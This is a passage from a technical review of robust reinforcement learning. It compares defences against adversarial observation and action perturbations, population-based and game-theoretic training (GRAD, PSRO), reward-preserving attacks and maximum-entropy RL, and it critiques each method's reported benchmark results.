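| Random noise on both | 759.6 / 733.9 / 193.0 | 873.3 / 248.8 / 14.5 | 826.7 / 731.4 / 518.0 |
| Actions (NR-PPO) | 930.2 / 196.8 / 792.6 | 916.6 / 31.0 / 16.8 | 921.1 / 592.9 / 880.1 |
| Observations (ATLA-PPO) | 929.1 / 913.2 / 440.6 | 975.1 / 485.5 / 12.0 | 909.1 / 786.5 / 720.2 |
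| Naive mixed adversary (N-HYBRID-PPO) | 926.1 / 920.4 / – | 961.0 / 877.4 / – | 905.8 / 906.1 / – |
| Two-headed mixed adversary (ASA-PPO) | 931.8 / – / 922.4 | 885.5 / – / 797.6 | 907.6 / – / 915.2 |

The difference was clearest on FingerSpin, where the agent trained with ASA-PPO scored 797.6 under the ASA-PPO adversary, compared with 16.8 for the action specialist and 12.0 for the observation specialist. On CheetahRun the scores were much closer, at 915.2, 880.1 and 720.2 in the same order. Without an attack, training with ASA-PPO lowered scores only slightly compared with no defence, by about 45 points on FingerSpin and 12 or fewer on the other two tasks. Random noise was the worst preparation overall, as it lowered the undisturbed score on every task and gave almost no protection on FingerSpin.

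Neither publication reports how large the two perturbations were, so the evidence about the balance between them comes from these scores. Erdem and Üre infer that the naive adversary concentrates on observations because the observation specialist withstands it better than the action specialist does. On PendulumSwingup, for instance, the observation specialist scores 913.2 and the action specialist scores 196.8.

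The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for the ASA-PPO adversary. The action specialist does better than the observation specialist on all three tasks, by 352 points on PendulumSwingup and 160 on CheetahRun. Erdem and Üre correctly describe the two specialists' results as more comparable than before, but the order has reversed. The new adversary may have shifted towards attacking actions instead of balancing the two types of attack.

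The ASA-PPO adversary did more damage than the naive adversary to the observation specialist and to the agent trained on noise, but less to the action specialist on two of the three tasks. A cautious tester would give each agent the lower of its scores under the two adversaries. On CheetahRun, the action specialist would then have 592.9 and the observation specialist 720.2, whereas the action specialist scores higher under the ASA-PPO adversary alone.

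The PendulumSwingup results need particular care because the scores vary so widely. Under the naive adversary, the action specialist had a mean of 196.8 and a standard deviation of 393.6, exactly twice the mean. Four successes in 20 episodes would produce these figures if each success scored 984 and each failure scored 0. The agent trained on noise shows the same pattern under the ASA-PPO adversary, with a mean of 193.0 and a standard deviation of 386.0. In this task the pendulum mostly either comes up or doesn't, so a mean of 200 describes an agent that occasionally works perfectly rather than one that always works badly. A few lucky episodes can move that mean by a hundred points.

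The standard deviations also measure only the variation across a single trained agent's episodes, not between training runs, and five runs is a small sample for estimating a median.

### Were the mixed adversaries strong enough?

Erdem and Üre also used single attacks to test the agents trained on mixed attacks. Each cell gives the score under an action attack, followed by the score under an observation attack.

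| Trained with | PendulumSwingup | FingerSpin | CheetahRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-HYBRID-PPO | 921.3 / 679.0 | 816.7 / 806.0 | 854.5 / 832.7 |
| ASA-PPO | 921.5 / 932.2 | 875.4 / 833.1 | 889.9 / 868.1 |

ASA-PPO scores higher in every column, although by only 0.2 under action attacks on PendulumSwingup. The score of 679.0 has a standard deviation of 401.2, so this agent probably failed outright in some episodes.

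A comparison with the previous table shows that two agents scored higher under the mixed attack than under an observation attack alone. On CheetahRun, the ASA-PPO agent scored 907.6 without any attack, 868.1 under an observation attack alone, and 915.2 under the mixed attack. A mixed adversary with the same budgets can always copy an observation attack by leaving the actions alone, so a well-trained one would have brought the score down to 868.1 or lower. The N-HYBRID-PPO agent has the same anomaly on all three tasks. On PendulumSwingup, for example, it scored 679.0 under an observation attack alone and 920.4 under the mixed attack.

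So the mixed adversaries in these tests were far from the worst case for the agents trained on mixed attacks. This is probably because each of these agents faced only its own kind of mixed adversary, possibly the same one it had learned to beat in training. Neither publication states that the adversaries were retrained against each finished agent. Erdem and Üre write that they replaced the specialists' training adversaries with mixed attackers, which suggests they reused existing ones.

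The specialists' failures on FingerSpin prove that these agents are vulnerable, even though the reused adversaries never trained against them, because adversaries trained against them could only do more damage. The high scores of the agents trained on mixed attacks are upper limits, and an adversary retrained against those agents might lower the scores considerably.

Even so, mixed training probably helped. ASA-PPO's lowest scores under any reported attack are 921.5 on PendulumSwingup, 797.6 on FingerSpin and 868.1 on CheetahRun. On the same tasks, the observation specialist's lowest scores under the mixed attacks alone are 440.6, 12.0 and 720.2. It is less certain whether the two-headed adversary is better to train against than the naive one. Finding out would require testing ASA-PPO agents against the naive adversary and N-HYBRID-PPO agents against the two-headed one, but the table has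 dashes in those cells.

The action-only scores are also less impressive when compared with an undefended agent's. On CheetahRun with $\eta = 0.10$, every agent in Erdem's grid, including the undefended one, scores roughly 895 or more, so ASA-PPO's 889.9 is no improvement.

Erdem and Üre found that mixed attacks did the most damage to undefended agents, especially at large budgets. This is almost inevitable because, as Erdem notes, the mixed adversary has a larger total budget, with the full allowance for both observations and actions. A comparison at equal total budgets would be more informative, but it would need a common metric for observation and action perturbations, which is missing.

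### Changed mass and damping

The same agents were then tested under altered physics without an adversary. According to Erdem, the tests changed the mass on PendulumSwingup and CheetahRun and the damping on FingerSpin, from 0.25 to 2 times the normal value in steps of 0.25. All methods did about equally well at the normal value and got worse away from it. Agents trained on mixed attacks handled mild changes, but their performance fell more sharply at the extremes than that of agents trained on either attack type alone. The results appear only as plots.

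Erdem and Üre offer two explanations. The first is that changed physics puts the agent in situations that neither attack produces. The second is that agents trained on mixed attacks faced a stronger adversary, so they may have specialised more in resisting it. They conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to changed physics are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does not improve the other.

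That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. The budgets were tiny compared with the changes in mass, so action training had little chance to help, whether or not it transfers in principle. By the earlier argument about the puck, an adversary with $\eta = 0.05$ can imitate a pendulum at most about 5 per cent heavier than normal, but the first heavier pendulum in the test was 25 per cent heavier. Even at $\eta = 0.25$, the largest budget, the limit would be a third heavier.

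None of this explains why mixed training did worse than training on one attack. The stronger-adversary explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by training specialists whose total budget matches the mixed adversary's. Erdem and Üre don't discuss how the action specialist compared with the undefended agent when the mass changed, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the gains that Tessler and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found.

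### Setting an attack's strength by the return it leaves

Many of these difficulties come from choosing $\kappa$ and $\eta$ by hand. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) instead sets an attack's strength according to its consequences. In the paper's example, an agent that briefly loses its sight in an open field can recover, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes the crossing impossible. A fixed budget is therefore too weak in the field or too strong on the bridge.

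They call an attack $\xi$ $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^*_{\text{none}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Each $Q^*$ is the return of the best policy for a given situation: under the attack $\xi$, under the worst allowed attack, and under no attack. If the best possible return is 1000 without an attack and 200 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.7$ requires that the best possible return under $\xi$ be at least 760. The agent may not achieve this return, but a policy that does always exists for it to learn.

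The best policies are unknown in practice, so the program uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A critic estimates the copy's return at each attack strength. The program tries 40 strengths, finds the largest that satisfies the condition, and uses it to draw a random strength for that step. The random draw gives the critic data on both weak and strong attacks. An ordinary gradient method determines the direction of the attack.

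Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from a normally trained SAC agent and attacking only its observations. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength became robust mainly near that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection. The adaptive attack with $\alpha = 0.7$ did better than both and kept more of the normal performance. Very high and very low values of $\alpha$ worked less well.

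The failure of fixed strengths complicates any cross-test, because if robustness transfers poorly even between two strengths of the same attack, a weak result against a different attack may partly reflect a mismatch in strength. Erdem and Üre partly addressed this by testing all 25 pairs of budgets.

Schott and colleagues prove that if the worst allowed attack destroys all reward everywhere, the strongest reward-preserving attack leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In that case, an agent trained with this method can learn to recover on the narrow bridge but has no reason to prefer a wider one.

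Although $\alpha$ refers to returns, it doesn't quite provide the common unit that $\kappa$ and $\eta$ lack, because it measures each attack against its own worst case. Suppose the best return is 900, and the worst action attack lowers it to 800 while the worst observation attack lowers it to 100. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the action attack must leave a return of 870 and the observation attack only 660. To match the two, both attacks would have to leave the same return, for example 800. Schott and colleagues have not applied the method to disturbed actions, and they leave experiments on changed dynamics to future work.

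## GRAD: game-theoretic training against observation, action and mixed attacks

The two-headed adversary in ASA-PPO covers two kinds of attack, but it is a single opponent that keeps changing, so an agent can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to handle earlier ones. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead keep every adversary and train each new agent against a mixture of them. They use this method, GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense), against observation attacks, action attacks and both at once.

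### Several adversaries instead of one

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the weakness of training against a single adversary using the example of a robot that walks east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops. Adding random variation to the wind hardly helps. If the variation is small, the robot can still rely on the wind's direction, and if it is large, the gusts cancel out on average. The robot doesn't learn in either case to handle a strong, steady wind that could come from the north or the south.

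The method trains several adversaries and draws one at random for each episode. Each adversary starts from different random weights and learns only from the episodes it is drawn for. If the agent learns to resist pushes from one direction, an adversary can do more damage by pushing from the opposite direction. The adversaries can change the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25.

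Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the robots' physics, so their experiment also measures transfer from disturbed actions to changed dynamics. Unlike Tessler and colleagues, they tabulate the returns. The main tests below vary torso mass and overall friction, and the researchers also used these tests to choose the training settings. The held-out tests apply extreme friction to individual body parts. Each number is an average over ten training runs.

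| Robot and tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, main | 1182 | 1094 | 2039 | 2021 | 2662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah, main | 5659 | 5593 | 5912 | 6323 | 3864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant, main | 6336 | 6349 | 6432 | 6438 | 6743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

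Domain randomisation trains directly on the masses and frictions used in the main tests, so it serves as the dynamics specialist. On the held-out Hopper tests, training against three adversaries achieved 97 per cent of the specialist's gain over the undefended agent, while training against one achieved 38 per cent. On Ant, the number of adversaries made almost no difference. On HalfCheetah, the specialist did worse than the undefended agent because learning to handle very low friction made it worse at everything else.

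Another test swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three still did well after the swap. This test is less convincing than the table, because each adversary in a population of three learns from only a third of the episodes and may be a weaker opponent. On Hopper, performance in the held-out tests peaked at three adversaries and declined with more, possibly for the same reason.

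Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a good theory of why populations of adversaries help. The agent may be learning to handle a mixture of attacks, as in the wind example, or a larger population may just be more likely to contain one strong adversary.

### How GRAD builds its population

In Vinitsky's method, all the adversaries keep changing, so an old attack can still disappear from training. GRAD freezes each policy once it is trained and sets how often it is used. This procedure comes from policy space response oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced for games between learning agents.

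PSRO looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Often the equilibrium strategies are mixtures. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to some other choice, and the best strategy is to pick all three equally often. GRAD searches for such mixtures in rounds:

1. Run every agent against every adversary and record the average returns in a payoff matrix.
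2. Compute the equilibrium of this matrix, which gives a probability for each agent and each adversary.
3. Train a new agent with PPO against frozen adversaries, drawn with their equilibrium probabilities.
4. Train a new adversary against frozen agents, drawn in the same way, with the agent's reward reversed in sign.
5. Add both to the populations, fill in the missing returns and start the next round.

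Each new policy is an approximate best response, which means it does nearly as well as possible against the other side's current mixture. Alternating training, as in ATLA, resembles a version of this procedure that always puts all the probability on the latest opponent.

Suppose there are two agents and two adversaries, with these invented returns:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3000 | 1000 |
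| Agent 2 | 1500 | 2500 |

Let $p$ be the probability of using agent 1. The agents' mixture is safest when its return is the same against both adversaries:

$$3000p + 1500(1-p) = 1000p + 2500(1-p).$$

This gives $p = 1/3$ and a return of 2000. Agent 1 alone guarantees only 1000, and agent 2 alone guarantees only 1500. The same calculation for the adversaries gives each a probability of one half.

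A new agent now trains on episodes split evenly between the two adversaries. Say it scores 2400 against the first and 2200 against the second, an average of 2300, which beats 2000. A new adversary also trains against the agents' mixture. It holds agent 1 to 1800 and agent 2 to 1200, a weighted average of 1400, so the mixture was less safe than it looked. If the new agent and new adversary were both exact best responses, the value of the full game would lie between 1400 and 2300, and GRAD would stop once this gap became small.

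If the new agent scores 1400 against the new adversary, the matrix becomes:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3000 | 1000 | 1800 |
| Agent 2 | 1500 | 2500 | 1200 |
| Agent 3 | 2400 | 2200 | 1400 |

In the new equilibrium, agents 1 and 3 each have a probability of one half, adversary 2 has one quarter and adversary 3 has three quarters. The value is 1600. Agent 2 and adversary 1 now have zero probability but stay in the matrix, so adversary 1 can return to the mixture if a later agent is vulnerable to it.

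This memory matters because adversaries can forget effective attacks during training. In the wind-farm experiments of *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), adversaries at the end of an alternating "arms race" disrupted an expert controller less than first-round adversaries had.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many actions. It must get there eventually because every round before then adds a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist. This gives only a weak limit on the number of rounds, since even 20 states with two actions each allow more than a million policies. The proof also assumes that every new policy is close to a best response, which PPO can't guarantee, and it doesn't cover the robots in the experiments, whose actions are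 continuous torques.

### Perturbations that change slowly

Most of the attacks described so far can reverse direction at every step, but a real gust of wind or a miscalibrated sensor usually persists. Liang and colleagues therefore define temporally coupled perturbations, which have a second limit. Let $p_t$ be what the adversary adds to the observation or action at step $t$. Then

$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon.$$

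The second budget $\bar\epsilon$ is usually a fifth of the first. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.01$, a sensor error takes at least ten steps to go from +0.05 to −0.05. The second budget has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$.

An agent trained on independent perturbations may rely on those perturbations changing quickly. For example, if an agent averages its last ten readings, errors that alternate between +0.05 and −0.05 cancel out, but errors that all equal +0.05 leave the average off by 0.05. A steady push is also harder to balance against than pushes from alternating sides. Liang and colleagues show this with WocaR, a defence that estimates the worst-case return without training an adversary. The WocaR agent stayed upright under standard observation attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones.

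In principle, a coupled attack can't do more damage than the strongest standard attack, because a standard adversary can also change its perturbation slowly. Yet when Liang and colleagues relaxed $\bar\epsilon$ above 0.02, the WocaR agent's return went up. The adversary had more options but did less damage, so it must have missed stronger attacks. They argue that coupling narrows the search, which helps the adversary find strong attacks. If so, older defences look weaker against coupled attacks partly because the standard adversaries used to test them missed strong attacks.

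Coupling also does not always make an attack more like a change in physics. For the earlier puck with mass 1.25, the missing force is $0.2a_t$, so it changes in proportion to the agent's action. An adversary with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.04$ can imitate the heavier puck only while the action changes by no more than 0.2 per step. A constant wind or a fixed sensor offset fits the definition much better.

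### Results on five simulated robots

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each method ten times and reported the run with median robustness. They also trained standard and coupled adversaries from scratch for every finished agent, which avoids the main doubt about Erdem and Üre's mixed-attack scores.

In the observation tests, the adversary used Sun and colleagues' method. The baselines were WocaR and two versions of ATLA, one trained on coupled attacks. Under coupled attacks, GRAD's return was on average 45 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's.

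For action attacks, GRAD's baselines were WocaR and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 17 per cent under standard attacks and by 40 per cent under coupled attacks.

The mixed adversary disturbs observations and actions in the same step. It chooses one direction in which to push the policy and translates it into both a false observation and a change to the action. Liang and colleagues also trained a comparison agent, Mixed-ATLA, in alternation with the same kind of coupled mixed adversary. GRAD had the highest return on all five robots under standard mixed attacks, leading by more than 20 per cent on Humanoid. Under coupled mixed attacks, it led by at least 10 per cent on every robot and by 30 per cent on several. Without attacks, its returns were comparable to those of the other methods.

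Mixed-ATLA is the most useful comparison because it trained on the same attacks without a population. But GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task. Some of GRAD's lead may come from the longer training, and giving ATLA the same number of steps would have shown how much.

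An additional test used a pattern of errors that GRAD had not seen in training. It applied the coupling limit to the average perturbation over the past ten steps instead of the last perturbation alone:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 2334 | 2137 | 3669 | 2689 | 1573 |
| WocaR | 2256 | 2619 | 4228 | 3229 | 2017 |
| GRAD | 2869 | 3134 | 4439 | 3617 | 2736 |

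GRAD's lead over the better rival ranged from 5 per cent on HalfCheetah to 36 per cent on Humanoid. The HalfCheetah lead of 211 is smaller than the standard deviation of either agent's score, so it could be due to chance.

Training GRAD took about 20 hours on a single V100 GPU for each of the three easier robots and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. Vinitsky's simpler populations were much less expensive and took no longer to run than a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues estimated that reproducing their entire paper would cost about 100 dollars.

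### What GRAD shows about transfer

GRAD works against several kinds of attack, but in the main experiments Liang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each. They did not test the agent trained on observation attacks under action attacks, or the agent trained on action attacks under observation attacks. They tested the mixed agent only under mixed attacks, so its scores don't show whether it handles both kinds equally well. The results show that one training method can produce good specialists for different attacks, but not that one agent's robustness transfers between them.

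WocaR is the only defence against false observations that was also tested against action attacks. GRAD outperformed it in those tests, but they included no undefended agent, so we can't tell from them how much WocaR's robustness transfers.

Another test, called "model uncertainty", replaces the agent's action with a random one with a probability of up to 20 per cent. Liang and colleagues compare this to a change in the robot's weight, but despite the test's name, it is much closer to Tessler's probabilistic action perturbation than to a change in dynamics. GRAD did better than the action-robust baselines without having trained on random replacements, so its robustness extended to a new kind of action disturbance.

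The GRAD paper also includes a small test with actual changes to the physics. It compares GRAD with two versions of RNAC (robust natural actor-critic), a method designed for uncertain dynamics. Each cell gives the return with normal physics, then the return after the change.

| Robot and change | RNAC, version 1 | RNAC, version 2 | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stiffer leg joint | 3502 / 2359 | 3254 / 2289 | 3482 / 2692 |
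| Walker2d, stiffer foot joint | 4322 / 4078 | 4248 / 4129 | 4359 / 4204 |
| HalfCheetah, limited back motor | 5524 / 768 | 5569 / 1143 | 6047 / 1369 |

The paper doesn't specify which attack this GRAD agent trained on, and the table has no undefended agent. Matching a dynamics specialist would be impressive if the GRAD agent trained on false observations or disturbed actions. But an ordinary PPO agent might also have scored about 4100 on the Walker2d test, where every agent lost less than 6 per cent of its return.

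The choice of changes also favours agents trained on disturbed actions. A stiff joint acts like a spring where the robot has a motor, so an action adversary with a large enough budget could produce the same torque. Limiting a motor's range is more obviously a change to the action. A heavier torso would be a harder test because no motor moves it directly.

### Populations drawn from several families

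PSRO allows adversaries that attack in different ways. One column of the payoff matrix could represent an adversary that falsifies observations, another an adversary that disturbs the motors, and a third a robot with a heavy torso. A single agent could then train against the equilibrium mixture of these.

This would not automatically balance the disturbances. If every agent scores lower under the observation adversary than under the action adversary, the equilibrium gives the action adversary a probability of zero. The agent would then train only on false observations, much as happened with the naive mixed adversary of Erdem and Üre. The designer would still have to set comparable budgets or require a minimum probability for each type of adversary.

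*RobustVLA* (2025) uses a similar idea to train robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. At each training step, the upper confidence bound algorithm picks one type of disturbance from a list, favouring types that have done the most harm so far and types it has rarely tried. Unlike GRAD, *RobustVLA* looks for the most harmful type instead of an equilibrium mixture, and all of its disturbances are changes to the input, such as sensor noise, different lighting or irrelevant objects.

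*COvolve* (2026) applies PSRO to changes in the environment. Language models write both the policies and the environments, and each new environment has to be difficult for the current mixture of policies. The population opposing the agent therefore contains whole tasks instead of adversaries that interfere with it, but *COvolve* doesn't combine these tasks with false observations or faulty motors.

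Other recent work takes up one part of GRAD at a time. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply coupled observation attacks to agents that must also keep a safety cost below a limit. In their version, the allowed change grows with each perturbation:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

The coupling therefore loosens during an episode and stops mattering once $\bar\epsilon_t$ exceeds twice the ordinary budget. They use a network that estimates the worst-case safety cost instead of training an adversary. They report rewards up to 1.34 times higher than those of earlier methods and large reductions in safety costs, but only for observation attacks. *SAJA* (2025) is a method for attacking teams of agents, not for training them. It combines observation and action attacks, first falsifying what an agent sees and then altering the action it chooses.

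A broader comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 17 algorithms over 273 combinations of disturbance settings. Robust methods did better than ordinary ones on average, but their strengths did not reliably match the disturbances they were designed for. The library includes ATLA and domain randomisation but neither GRAD nor Vinitsky's populations, so it doesn't test whether training against a population of adversaries gives broader protection than training against one.

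## Entropy bonuses as protection against changed rewards and dynamics

All the defences so far prepare an agent for a disturbance chosen in advance. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a bonus for choosing its actions at random, which SAC and several other common algorithms already do to encourage exploration. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, argue that the same bonus protects an agent against changed rewards and dynamics. If they are right, a single term in the training objective gives some protection against both perturbation families.

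### What the bonus rewards

The entropy of a policy in state $s$ measures how unpredictable its action is:

$$\mathcal H_\pi(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The entropy of the agent's policy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The agent maximises its expected return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy at each step, where $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. Eysenbach and Levine set $\alpha = 1$ in their analysis.

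Suppose an episode lasts one step and the agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. Always taking the better action has zero entropy, so it scores 2.00. The best policy for this objective is the softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. It takes the better action 73 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.73 and an entropy of 0.58, so it scores 2.31. The agent gives up 0.27 of its expected reward to act less predictably.

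### Which reward changes the bonus covers

In the one-step case, an adversary may replace the reward $r$ by any $\tilde r$ that satisfies

$$\log \sum_a \exp\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

For longer episodes, the theorem sums the left-hand side over the steps and averages it over the states the agent visits. The adversary can therefore make large changes in a few states and small ones elsewhere. Under the theorem, the worst expected return over this set equals the entropy objective. This extends a result from *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019).

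The equality holds only for $\epsilon = 0$. For a larger budget, the worst return is the entropy objective minus $\epsilon$, a term missing from the published proof. The correction matters because a budget of zero is of little use. Each exponential must then be at most 1, so the adversary can't lower any reward, and even the original rewards fall outside the set. With two actions, the budget must be at least $\log 2$, about 0.69, to include the original rewards.

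At that budget, the softmax policy guarantees a reward of at least $2.31 - 0.69 = 1.62$, while always taking the first action guarantees only 1.31. The table shows the two policies' rewards under particular changes.

| Rewards of the two actions | Budget needed | Softmax policy | Always the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (unchanged) | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 and 3 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
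| 1 and 2 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.69 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The entropy bonus helps when the action that looked worse in training turns out to be better. It doesn't help when the action that looked better in training loses value and the other gains none, or when both lose the same amount. A larger budget includes those cases too, but it lowers the guarantee by as much as it raises $\epsilon$.

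Eysenbach and Levine found that, with $\epsilon = 0$, the set of rewards an agent is protected against shrinks as the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ rises. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the set grows to include every reward function that is higher than the original for every action. Those rewards can't lower any agent's return, so the size of the set is a poor measure of protection.

### The dynamics result and its adjusted reward

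For changed dynamics, the adversary replaces the transition function $p$ by some $\tilde p$. The budget now limits

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \log \sum_{a,s'} \frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\Big] \le \epsilon,$$

with integrals in place of sums for continuous states and actions. The ratio is large when a next state that is likely in training becomes unlikely under the new dynamics. The agent must also train on a more pessimistic reward than the one it will be scored on:

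$$\bar r = \frac1T \log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal H[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and the original reward must be positive. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours places where the outcome is already uncertain. Computing this entropy requires a model of the dynamics, unless the noise is the same everywhere.

If $J$ is the entropy objective for $\bar r$ under the normal dynamics, the published theorem gives $T e^{J}$ as a lower bound on the worst-case score. This bound omits the same term. In a single-step problem where two actions both earn 1 and lead to the same state, the uniform policy has $J = \log 2$. The bound is therefore 2, but the agent can earn only 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus included. The corrected bound is $T e^{J-\epsilon}$. For a fixed budget, the same policy maximises both bounds, so the corrected bound still supports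 using the entropy bonus, but with a weaker guarantee.

The adjusted reward limits what the theorem implies for ordinary SAC agents. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust for the reward it trains on. If the next-state entropy is constant, the guarantee for an agent trained on reward $r$ covers a different reward, which is proportional to $e^{Tr}$, where $T$ is the episode length. In an episode of 1,000 steps, raising $r$ by 0.01 multiplies the covered reward by about 22,000.

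The set also leaves out the usual tests on simulated robots. MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic, so a heavier walker lands in a slightly different state, and the normal next state has zero probability. This makes the ratio infinite, so no budget is large enough to include the change. Deterministic dynamics also violate the theorem's assumption that the next state has finite entropy when states are continuous. In the paper's example with Gaussian noise, the adversary can shift the next state only if it also widens the noise. Any success with changed masses must therefore come from something the theorem doesn't describe.

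### Experiments with the bonus

Eysenbach and Levine repeated the mass tests of Tessler and colleagues with SAC, using five training runs and 30 test episodes per run. With a large entropy coefficient, SAC was competitive with both action-robust methods and sometimes better, although they show these results only as plots. Because SAC is a stronger learning algorithm than DDPG, which the action-robust methods use, they also tried giving those methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These changes made little difference, except on Hopper, where the probabilistic action-robust method with larger networks performed best for heavy robots.

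Varying the coefficient within SAC is a better test of the bonus itself. In one task, a robot arm had to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters moved the puck sideways after 20 steps. All the agents did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with larger displacements. In another task, an arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the experimenters searched for the hole position that most harmed each agent's performance. Standard and maximum-entropy agents both succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both failed after larger shifts.

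The proposed explanation is that a random policy learns many routes to the goal, and some still work after the change. Noise alone doesn't have this effect. In a navigation task with a new obstacle, adding noise to a standard agent's actions helped it get past the obstacle but also sent it into costly areas. The maximum-entropy agent acted predictably near those areas and more randomly once it was clear of them.

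One test of changed dynamics disturbed the observations instead. The main text describes moving a button that a robot arm has to press, but according to the appendix, the code altered the observations so that the button appeared to be elsewhere. The maximum-entropy agent did better, which is limited evidence that the bonus also protects against false observations, since the result is an average over only ten episodes of one task.

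The reward experiment is less informative. It compared SAC on four simulated control tasks with a standard policy-gradient method and with training against an adversarially chosen reward. Only SAC did well under the worst reward in the theorem's set, which is $r - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. But the average of that reward is the expected return plus the entropy, which is the objective SAC maximises, while the standard method leaves out the entropy term. The experiment therefore confirms that SAC can optimise its own objective, but it doesn't test reward errors that a designer might plausibly make.

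A smaller experiment started from given reward functions instead. On ten problems, each with five actions and five possible rewards, the researchers searched for a training reward whose robust set contained all five rewards. Maximum-entropy training on that reward achieved 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case score, compared with 60 per cent for choosing at random and 56 per cent for training on the lowest of the five rewards for each action. The bonus can therefore protect against chosen reward errors, but someone must first list the errors and solve for a suitable training reward.

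### An exchange rate between rewards and transitions

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the opposite direction, starting from a set of possible changes and deriving the penalty that protects against them.

Suppose an adversary can change the rewards in state $s$ by a list of errors $\delta$, one per action, whose Euclidean length is at most $a_r$. It doesn't know which action the agent will draw. The expected loss is greatest when the errors are proportional to the policy's probabilities, which gives

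$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le a_r} \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\delta(a) = -a_r\,\|\pi_s\|.$$

The length $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for an even mixture of two actions. Randomising therefore makes the adversary spread its budget. The same calculation applies to a table of changes to the transition probabilities, with length at most $a_P$. With both adversaries present, the worst-case value $v$ of a policy satisfies

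$$v(s) = r^\pi(s) + \gamma P^\pi v(s) - a_r\|\pi_s\| - \gamma\, a_P\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|,$$

where $r^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the policy's average reward and transitions in the normal model, and $\|v\|$ is the length of the list of all state values.

Unlike the entropy bonus, this penalty doesn't always make a stochastic policy best. With rewards of 2 and 1, always taking the better action is best until $a_r$ exceeds 1, the difference between the rewards. At $a_r = 2$, the best policy takes the better action 69 per cent of the time and has a worst-case reward of 0.18, compared with 0 for always taking the better action.

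Since both penalties multiply the same $\|\pi_s\|$, a transition budget has the same effect as a reward budget of

$$a_r = \gamma\,\|v\|\,a_P.$$

If half of 100 states have a worst-case value of 40, the other half have 60, and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $\|v\|$ is about 510 and the exchange rate is about 505. A transition budget of 0.001 therefore has the same effect as a reward budget of 0.505. An agent trained against either of these budgets is also the specialist for the other, so robustness transfers completely between rewards and transitions in this model.

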